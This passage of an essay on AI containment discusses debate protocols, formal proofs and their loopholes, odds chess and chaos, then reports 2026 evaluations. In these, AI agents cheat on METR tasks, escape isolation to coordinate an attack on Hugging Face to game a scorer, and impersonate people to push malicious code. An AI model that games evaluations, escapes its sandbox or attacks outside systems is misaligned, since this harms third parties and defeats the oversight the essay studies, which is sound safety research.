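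If the graphs are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited power can always tell which. If they are the same, the prover's claim is false and the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess how the coin landed, however intelligent it is. A false claim survives one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

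This guarantee depends on the prover not knowing how the coin landed. If the prover can read the checker's memory, or predict a badly made random number generator, it will answer correctly every time and the false claim will survive all 20 rounds. Other protocols for the same problem let the prover see the coin flips, but they ask it a different kind of question.

The company's engineers could also use secret coin flips to choose half of the agent's changes for close inspection. An agent that knows this rule still can't tell which changes they will inspect. But the odds are worse for the company than for the checker in the graph game. A prover with a false claim must get past the checker 20 times in a row to be believed, while a single harmful change has an even chance of escaping inspection and may be enough to expose the customer records.

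Complexity theorists later proved that interactive proofs work for PSPACE, a very large class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long to carry out. So a weak checker can, in principle, get reliable answers to these questions from an all-powerful but untrusted prover.

### Two debaters and a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) has a similar aim for questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

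A board game shows why this could help. To find out whether White can force a win, the judge might have to consider every move by White, every reply by Black, and so on, which is far too many combinations in a long game. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to look at the final position of a single game. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when White could force a win.

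Irving and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only calculations of reasonable length. Without the debate, the judge can answer only questions in NP, the class of questions whose answers can be supported by a short proof that is quick to check.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge correctly checks the last step. It therefore covers a dishonest debater of unlimited ability only when the opposing debater is equally able. It doesn't show that training will produce such debaters, or that a tired person will judge them correctly. Irving and colleagues leave the question of how people behave to experiments. In their first experiment, two programs tried to persuade an image classifier about the identity of a handwritten digit when it could see only a few of the pixels.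 The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These results are encouraging, but the judge was a program and the digits were easy for people to read.

In the original theorem, the honest side may also need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, 2^100 steps is about 10^30, while a polynomial such as n^2 gives 10,000. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest strategy always succeeds in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many. They also extended the method to AI systems that behave partly at random. In these protocols, an honest debater can beat an opponent with vastly more computing power, as long as both have to follow the rules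 of the debate.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A debater may be sure that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, each hard to check. Bob knows the answer is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but he can't tell which. In earlier versions of debate, he had to choose one step to challenge. If only one is wrong, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it, and otherwise Alice appears to have answered him. Beth Barnes described this in 2020, and researchers call it the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't solve it by rejecting every long argument, because some long arguments are sound.

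Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each. Alice then chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, Bob believes that about one of the 1,000 steps is false, so he can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of his estimates is too high, she casts doubt on her own argument. If she says that one is too low, she has to defend a step that she may be unable to tell from the false one, and even if she succeeds, Bob's estimate was off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Bob needs only estimates that Alice can't show to be wrong, so he no longer has to find the flaw.

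*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports that an honest estimator can win against any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover. Correct arguments must be stable to win, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't overturn the conclusion. If Alice, the prover, makes a sound argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, Bob, the estimator, can give each step a probability of 99.9%, which is almost right, and still badly weaken the argument. If the steps were independent, his estimates would imply only a 37% chance that all of them are true. A protocol that rejected sound arguments like this one would be safe but would give people few answers.

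In this result, the opponent no longer has unlimited power compared with the honest side. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the theorem as ensuring that, for stable arguments, honest debaters can win with computing resources comparable to their opponents'. This is still valuable, since otherwise a liar could win just by making an argument more complicated. But a developer using the protocol should worry about one debater becoming much more capable than the other.

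Later theoretical work has also studied differences in ability between the participants and how much human input reliable supervision needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that the theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict, and that debaters can also use their statements for other purposes. For example, two agents might honestly debate whether a software repair works, and one might include a customer's details in remarks that are true and relevant. The judge would reach the right verdict, but the transcript would contain the customer's details.

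Someone who wants to rely on debate also has to connect the theorem to a trained system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl's rests on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, being good at it means the agent is mostly honest, the agent won't become much less honest in use, and the company can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the second claim. An agent could play poorly on purpose, or play well in training and change later, without contradicting the theorems. Buhl presents the sketch as a list of open research problems that would have to be solved before the case became convincing.

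### A proof about seL4 and a flaw in processors

Engineers have also proved that ordinary software keeps secrets, and then seen attackers bypass the proof. The kernel of an operating system controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory, so a mistake in it may let one program read another's passwords. seL4 is a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, which its developers verified with about 200,000 lines of proof. Böhme credits them with the first proof, in about 2013, that an industrial-strength, high-performance kernel of this type enforces its security policy on the flow of information between programs.

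About four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in the way processors save time by guessing. When a program checks whether a request is allowed, the processor may guess that it is and start on the next steps before the check finishes. During those steps it may read a secret number and then fetch an item from a memory location that depends on that number. If the guess was wrong, the processor throws the results away, but the fetched item stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can time a read of each possible location, and the fastest one reveals the secret number.

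According to Böhme, Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. The attack did not need a mistake in the proof's reasoning, because the proof was about a model of the system. Engineers now know that the real system also needs running times that don't depend on secrets, which the proof had not established. The fortress computer in the first section had the same weakness, since its builder had proved what the program could answer but not how long it would take.

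A loophole can be inside a model or outside it. Suppose a company models its network as a diagram of every permitted connection between its computers. If an agent can reach the customer records by combining three of those connections in a way nobody noticed, the loophole is inside the model, and a search of the diagram will find it. A correct proof that no such route exists holds however intelligent the agent is. But if an engineer's laptop holds a copy of the records and isn't on the diagram, the loophole is outside the model, and the agent can still get the records even though the proof is correct.

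Proofs against opponents with unlimited computing power rule out only the loopholes inside the proof's model. The duplicate Soviet pages and a leaked coin flip are outside it, and an unlimited opponent would use them too, so such a proof doesn't show that a real system is safe from a superintelligence. Böhme quotes the security researchers Herley and Van Oorschot, who warn that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks.

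Böhme gives many other examples. SHA-3 is a highly regarded method for turning data into a short fingerprint, but its most widely used implementation could write past the end of its allotted memory, and attackers could exploit this to run their own programs. In another case, Bognar and colleagues examined two designs for protecting sensitive programs, both with security proofs. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how an attacker could exploit every one.

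### What a failed proof tells the engineers

Despite these failures, Böhme thinks proofs are worth having, and says formally verified systems such as seL4 are among the most secure anyone has built. Engineers remove many faults while writing a proof, and the finished proof rules out large classes of attack.

A proof also helps when an attack succeeds. If the reasoning is valid and the system still leaks, then an assumption was false, the model left something out, or the engineers proved a property that was not quite the one they needed. After Spectre, for example, engineers paid more attention to timing. Engineers who have only tested their software may not even know, after a break-in, what they had been relying on.

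Böhme turns this into a procedure. Engineers verify a system, then attack the real implementation. When an attack works, they change the assumptions, the model or the required properties until the attack counts as a failure under the formal description. They then repair the system and verify it again, repeating the process until they can't find another attack. The philosopher Imre Lakatos similarly described mathematics as a process in which counterexamples lead mathematicians to sharpen their definitions and theorems.

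Identifying a false assumption shows engineers where to work, but they still have to find a true one to replace it, which can be harder than it sounds. After Spectre, the seL4 developers could require that the processor never runs ahead on a branch that depends on a secret. After Meltdown, a related flaw, they could also require that the number of times a program finds its data in the cache doesn't depend on secrets. Böhme notes that these rules cover only some of the shortcuts through which current or future processors may reveal secrets.

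It also matters whether anyone had written the assumption down, because an unstated assumption usually comes to light only when somebody breaks it. People who use RSA know that they depend on factoring being hard, so they can follow progress in quantum computing and change systems before it is too late. The rule against reusing pages of a one-time pad was also stated, so the company that duplicated the Soviet pads could have checked for repeated pages before sending them out.

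Researchers found and disclosed the Spectre flaw, and engineers could then change their software and processors. Böhme's procedure works only when, as with Spectre, people notice the failure and have a chance to try again. It would do little for a company whose agent copied the records and left no trace, and it gives no second chance on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

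## What can no opponent do, however intelligent?

A planner who may get only one try needs limits that hold the first time. Such limits exist, but the hardest ones to break mostly prevent things an opponent doesn't need to do.

### Four kinds of limit

Logical and mathematical limits are the most secure. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the right replies can get at least a draw, even against a perfect player. This follows from the rules, so no discovery will change it. But in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky points out that this guarantee holds only while the opponent can't act outside the game. A program that could turn its transistors into a radio might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face.

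Physical limits depend on theories that could be wrong, though some have passed so many tests that a planner can treat them as fixed. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so we can expect even an arbitrarily smart agent to fail. But physical limits still allow many harmful actions. Light needs about 20 milliseconds to reach a computer 3,000 kilometres away and return, but that delay wouldn't stop an agent from copying customer records.

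Limits of information are often more useful. An opponent can't work out a fact if nothing it observes depends on that fact. If the company chooses a password of 20 random letters and the agent never sees any trace of it, the agent has to guess, however intelligent it is. But planners easily misjudge what an opponent can observe. Security researchers have recovered a phone's encryption key by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub. The light's brightness varied slightly with the phone's calculations.

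Limits on time, money and access rule out the most actions, but they are also the easiest to lose. An agent with one hour, no budget and no internet connection can't do much, but it might persuade an engineer to give it more time, money and access. Some delays are harder to remove. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A superintelligence might design one in a minute, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow unless it understood them well enough to skip the experiment. The commenters disagree about how often it could skip experiments.

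### Playing chess without a rook

In chess, we can measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program far stronger than any human. Its developers run versions that start without some of their pieces, which chess players call giving odds.

An International Master typically has a rating of about 2400 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the world's best players are rated around 2800. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, counting a draw as half a win.

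Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The 17 human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela still scored 71%, moving at blitz speed and playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, reported three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a bot that gave up its queen in return for one of the human's knights.

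| Leela started without | Human players | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Two players, rated 2463 and 2081 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2 wins |
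| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Queen (human without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 at blitz | 3 minutes + 1 second | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet, faster than blitz | Drew the match |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize. At the shorter limit of three minutes with no extra seconds, Leela had scored over 86% in 300 games, mostly against International Masters.

An extra rook normally decides a game between two masters of equal strength, so these results are bad news for anyone who thinks that people will be safe because they start with more resources. But extra resources still help. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in a slow game, an even match would need a human rated about 2600 if Leela gives up a knight, and about 2400 if it gives up a rook. If Leela gives up its queen, the human can be weaker still, though the developers' 2024 estimates range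 from 2000 to 2700 depending on the time control.

More time also helps the humans a great deal. Comparing the two larger sets of rook games, the developers estimate that humans play about 600 rating points better in slow chess than in blitz, compared with the 500 or so they would normally expect. The comparison is rough because the two sets had different players, and many of those in Jerusalem were young and probably better than their ratings.

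A player who starts a rook up should beat Leela with correct play, however strong Leela is, just as a careful tic-tac-toe player can't be beaten. But no human in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some lost with 90–92%. A plan that wins in theory can therefore still fail, because the people carrying it out have to find the right replies, and a capable opponent will steer them into positions where those are hard to find.

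### What the chessboard leaves out

The human players in Jerusalem had to choose their moves against the clock and without help from a chess program. But a company can use other AI systems to check its agent, and it can stop the agent and think for a month.

Leela also had a lot of practice. When its developers first removed pieces from ordinary versions of the program, its play soon got much worse. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board. The developers trained networks specifically to play with fewer pieces, and by December 2025 the bots had played over a million games. An agent planning its first theft of customer records has no earlier thefts of its own to learn from, although it might be able to practise on a copy of the company's software.

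On the other hand, Leela can only move pieces. An unlimited opponent would also look for ways to distract the human, bribe the arbiter or take back a bad move.

Chess players also know roughly what an advantage is worth. In 2024 Leela's developers counted a knight as 3 points and a queen as 9, and each point Leela gave up lowered its rating by about 70. Nobody has comparable figures for real-world advantages. People will begin with most of the money, machinery and legal authority, but we don't know whether that is a small advantage or a very large one.

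### How an atom's width becomes two centimetres

Most real situations also involve much more uncertainty than chess. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring the system's current state makes its later behaviour impossible to predict. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works out how quickly this can happen.

A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the disks form a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. If the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance *b* from the disk's centre, it hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where *b* = *R* sin θ.

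A small error d*b* in the ball's position changes this angle by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ), which is at least d*b*/*R*. The bounce doubles the error in the angle, so the real path and the predicted path separate at an angle of at least 2d*b*/*R*. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error in its position has grown to at least

(2*L*/*R*) × d*b* = 5 × d*b*.

After *N* bounces, the error is at least 5^*N* times its initial size. An initial error of 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Better equipment can't eliminate the initial error, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain when its position is more certain.

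Better measurements help little even before they reach that limit. If the initial position is measured with an error of 0.1 mm, the error exceeds a disk's radius after four bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely delays this to the eighth bounce, and another thousandfold improvement to the twelfth.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence with as much thinking power and memory as you like, limited only by the laws of physics. They argue that for some tasks there is a low ceiling on what any intelligence can do. For example, detailed weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are worse than historical averages. Averages often remain predictable when particular events don't, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but it couldn't recover most of the lost detail.

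Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but as they acknowledge, it is still unknown whether this affects what whole people do. The limit on predicting the ball is therefore much better established than any limit on predicting an engineer.

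### An opponent may not need to predict

An opponent can often get results without making long predictions. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. They succeed by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the machine. Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought this undermined the argument, because if experts can keep a ball in play for days, the 12-bounce limit on prediction is very weak evidence about how good a player can get.

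Fast reactions can also make up for poor foresight. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but control systems correct small errors before they grow. Someone who badly wanted a high pinball score could also drag the ball with a magnet, or open the machine and change the score.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects more generally that the same reasoning would seem to show that people can't plan either, yet they do quite well in the same chaotic world by finding the predictable parts of it. Anyone using chaos to argue against an AI takeover would have to show that people have already found nearly everything predictable that is worth finding. That would be hard to reconcile with expecting much more scientific progress.

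I think the critics are right about pinball, but their examples all involve a player who can watch what happens and act again. Suppose the agent is trying to get an engineer to approve a harmful change. It can't predict in March who will be tired on a particular afternoon in June, but it doesn't need to if it can see how quickly the engineers are approving changes and wait until one of them is in a hurry. If the company hides the approval times, the agent has to guess, and each wrong guess may expose it. Chaos protects a plan best when the opponent gets little feedback and few attempts, and somebody has to enforce both limits.

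### Expecting to lose without knowing how

Yudkowsky argues that a weaker mind can't list everything a stronger opponent could do, which a planner would need in order to block each option. Someone in the 10th century, asked how people in the 20th might cool their houses, could suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but wouldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor. *Strong uncontainability* applies the term in its title to an agent with strategies like this, which we wouldn't expect to succeed even if someone described them to us in advance.

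We can still predict the result when we can't predict an opponent's moves. Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have played equally well by copying it. But people who couldn't foresee its moves could still expect it to beat them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that as we learn how strong a program is, we become surer that it will win and less sure what it will do next. So the objection that Yudkowsky can't explain exactly how a superintelligence would win doesn't refute his claim that it would.

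A better answer is to question the starting position. Nobody would bet on a grandmaster in a normal game against Leela. But if Leela had to start without its queen and the grandmaster had all afternoon to think, I would bet on the grandmaster, again without predicting any moves. So Yudkowsky's expectation about a superintelligence depends on how far ahead people start, as well as on how much smarter the machine is.

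A limit on what an opponent can do holds even when nobody can list the opponent's options, because it also covers actions nobody has imagined. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and tip over the board.

A planner should trust a limit more when people understand the subject well. Human psychology is complicated, and people have often exploited it in surprising ways, so a planner should expect more surprises there than in chemistry. Yudkowsky also asks why ours should be the first generation to have found the true laws of the universe. A precise, well-tested theory partly answers him for chemistry, but nobody has such a theory of persuasion. The entry on strong uncontainability asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, in the best case, of having contained an AI on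 an isolated computer with no rich way to communicate. It suggests 20% and 80% as possible answers without choosing between them.

### Could people survive an unaligned superintelligence?

The people who played Leela had no help from a computer, but Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, expects people to have powerful AI on their side. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, roughly one that doesn't follow the rules people have given it.

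Barak's example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Two hundred years ago, a country with those weapons might have ruled the world. Today North Korea is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an opponent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He agrees that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, we would be doomed.

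Barak makes this concrete by treating intelligence as something people get from computing power. Suppose it takes *r* units of computing power used for defence to stop one unit used for attack. The defenders are safe while they have more than *r* times as much as the attackers. Barak allows that *r* could be greater than 1, but he says it isn't infinite. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult, so that wiping out humanity would be extremely hard even for an opponent that could do terrible damage.

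Much of the disagreement that followed was about the size of *r*. Barak thought that 5,000 biology experts preparing defences would have a good chance against 50 trying to cause as much harm as possible. One critic doubted that a hundredfold advantage would be enough against mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Antibiotics might protect some people, but the critic knew of no clear way to save most large plants. Barak replied that he was no expert in biology but had still seen no reason to think the ratio was infinite. That doesn't fully answer the critic, because defenders with a hundredfold advantage would lose even if the ratio were only 1,000.

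Another critic pointed out that the defenders would have to cope with every dangerous technology, perhaps within a few years. If there were ten such technologies and people had an independent 90% chance of surviving each, they would have only a 35% chance of surviving them all. Barak hopes that well-behaved AI systems, having most of the computing power, would discover each danger first, giving people time to prepare.

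This hope also depends on the defenders' AI systems being loyal. If companies train their systems in similar ways, one flaw in the method could give all the systems the same unwanted goals, much as the seven keys in Yudkowsky's dialogue were all on one disk. A hundredfold advantage in computing power would not protect the defenders if most of it ran systems that would join the attacker. Barak expects companies to spend more on alignment because reliable systems will be more useful. His critics replied that a system only pretending to be loyal might be just as useful until it stopped pretending.

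Some of the critics were less pessimistic than this suggests. One thought that people might well win a war against a rogue AI substantially more capable than they are, depending on which AI systems they could use. Barak says that safety is not guaranteed and that an unaligned superintelligence could cause massive harm, but he claims that no single level of intelligence makes disaster certain. If he is right, governments and companies would have to keep checking how much computing power the defenders control and how far they can trust the systems running on it, because both could change quickly, unlike the laws of physics.

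## How often do today's AI systems find and use loopholes?

To judge how far ahead of AI systems people are, planners need to know how good these systems are at finding loopholes and how readily they use them. Several organisations measured this in 2026, mostly by testing models on programming and hacking. Their figures vary widely because the tests have different rules and definitions of misconduct, and because some use tasks that have no honest solution.

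### Cheating on METR's programming tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete by itself. It uses over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

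In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

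| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour estimate may be too low because it counts cheating as failure, even when the model could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model full credit for a long task that it may have bypassed in minutes. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

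A few long tasks can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose, to take an invented curve, that the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^0.6),

where *h* is the time horizon. If the model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, *h* is about 160 hours. If it completes 85% of them, *h* is about 290 hours. With only a handful of tasks that long, one or two disputed results could make this difference.

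The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, but this doesn't mean Sol cheated most of the time. METR also thinks cheating rates depend on how testers word the instructions. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research work.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also evaluates leading models, has seen the same behaviour. In July 2026, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

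### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into software. Each agent has to attack a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to find out the most its models could do. OpenAI reported the following month that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent.

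Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report an estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only that flaw, so many had a task with no honest solution, though nobody had intended this. Many of these agents began looking for a way to cheat.

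OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But they all installed software through one shared service, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. Later they found a way to reach the internet through it. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on this message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login details that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain administrator access to part of its network, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

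Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to find the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to fake an honest solution, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' inference that Hugging Face might host solutions, but on both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score.

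As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check into its scorer, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed. Hundreds of agents spent days on a difficult attack when a much easier loophole was already available, one that an unlimited opponent would have used at once. Their mistake was reasonable because they couldn't see the scorer, but it shows that a group can be very good at finding loopholes and still miss the best one.

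The agents were much more dangerous together than a planner would expect from testing them one at a time. After one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server reveal data and a second confirmed that it worked, hundreds of others switched to that attack without having to find their own. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest.

The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents you count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, then 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. These agents had already found the board and were mostly looking for a way to cheat, so they are not representative of all agents.

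What the agents were thinking is also less certain than what they did. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to read, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say the model made errors that took them some time to catch, and they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

### Unrequested attacks in AISI's tests

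AISI tests hacking ability on simulated networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of such a test with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the filters developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation.

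| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in 21% of its runs, but the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's long effort, and an agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If AISI had stopped that first agent sooner, the count might have been much lower.

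In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press one of the project's volunteers to approve the change. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. But AISI says several of them came close to succeeding, because only an alert person stopped them.

AISI had made mistakes in some of the task descriptions, which led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain why agents broke the rules, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed. Another cause was a gap in the instructions. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. AISI had assumed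 that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told.

AISI isn't yet sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so it is too early to conclude that they knowingly tried to deceive anyone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed more cases on the same day, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to break into outside systems, sometimes successfully.

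### Attacks that the testers asked for

AISI also measures how well models attack when asked to, which shows their ability but not how they behave unasked. One test simulates a 32-step break-in to a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* reports that a May update gave a figure of 6 in 10 for Mythos, but had not been able to check this against AISI's own publication.

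Ten attempts are too few to show that Mythos had improved. A model with a steady 45% chance of success on each attempt would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. The longer trend is much clearer, as no model could solve any of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles in April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

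Small improvements in a model's reliability at each step can also have large effects on long attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete the break-in 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 98.4% would double its completion rate to 60%. A company whose agent nearly always gets stuck at some step should therefore not assume that the next version will too.

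### Is GPT-6 Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol?

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Testers compared it with Sol in several ways, and the results seem to contradict each other.

AISI tested whether the models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, without being asked. Mythos 5 had tried to do this in AISI's July tests, but this time the whole setting was simulated. AISI found that Astra carried out these simulated attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

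OpenAI based its own test on the circumstances of the Hugging Face attack. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its permissions. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI calls Astra the better-aligned model in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
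|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a completed supply-chain attack, hacking filters off | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: goes beyond permitted scope when the task is difficult or impossible | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,000 tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

This may be partly because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so it could complete more attacks even if it attempted no more of them. The tests also present different temptations. OpenAI built its test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can avoid that failure and still make a different one. OpenAI later warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

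Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the launch announcement mentioned the 0% result but not the outside tests in which Astra had created fake identities and attempted attacks. Both results are consistent with Astra behaving better than Sol in most situations and worse in some. But the software company couldn't use the 0% figure to estimate how often Astra would break its rules.

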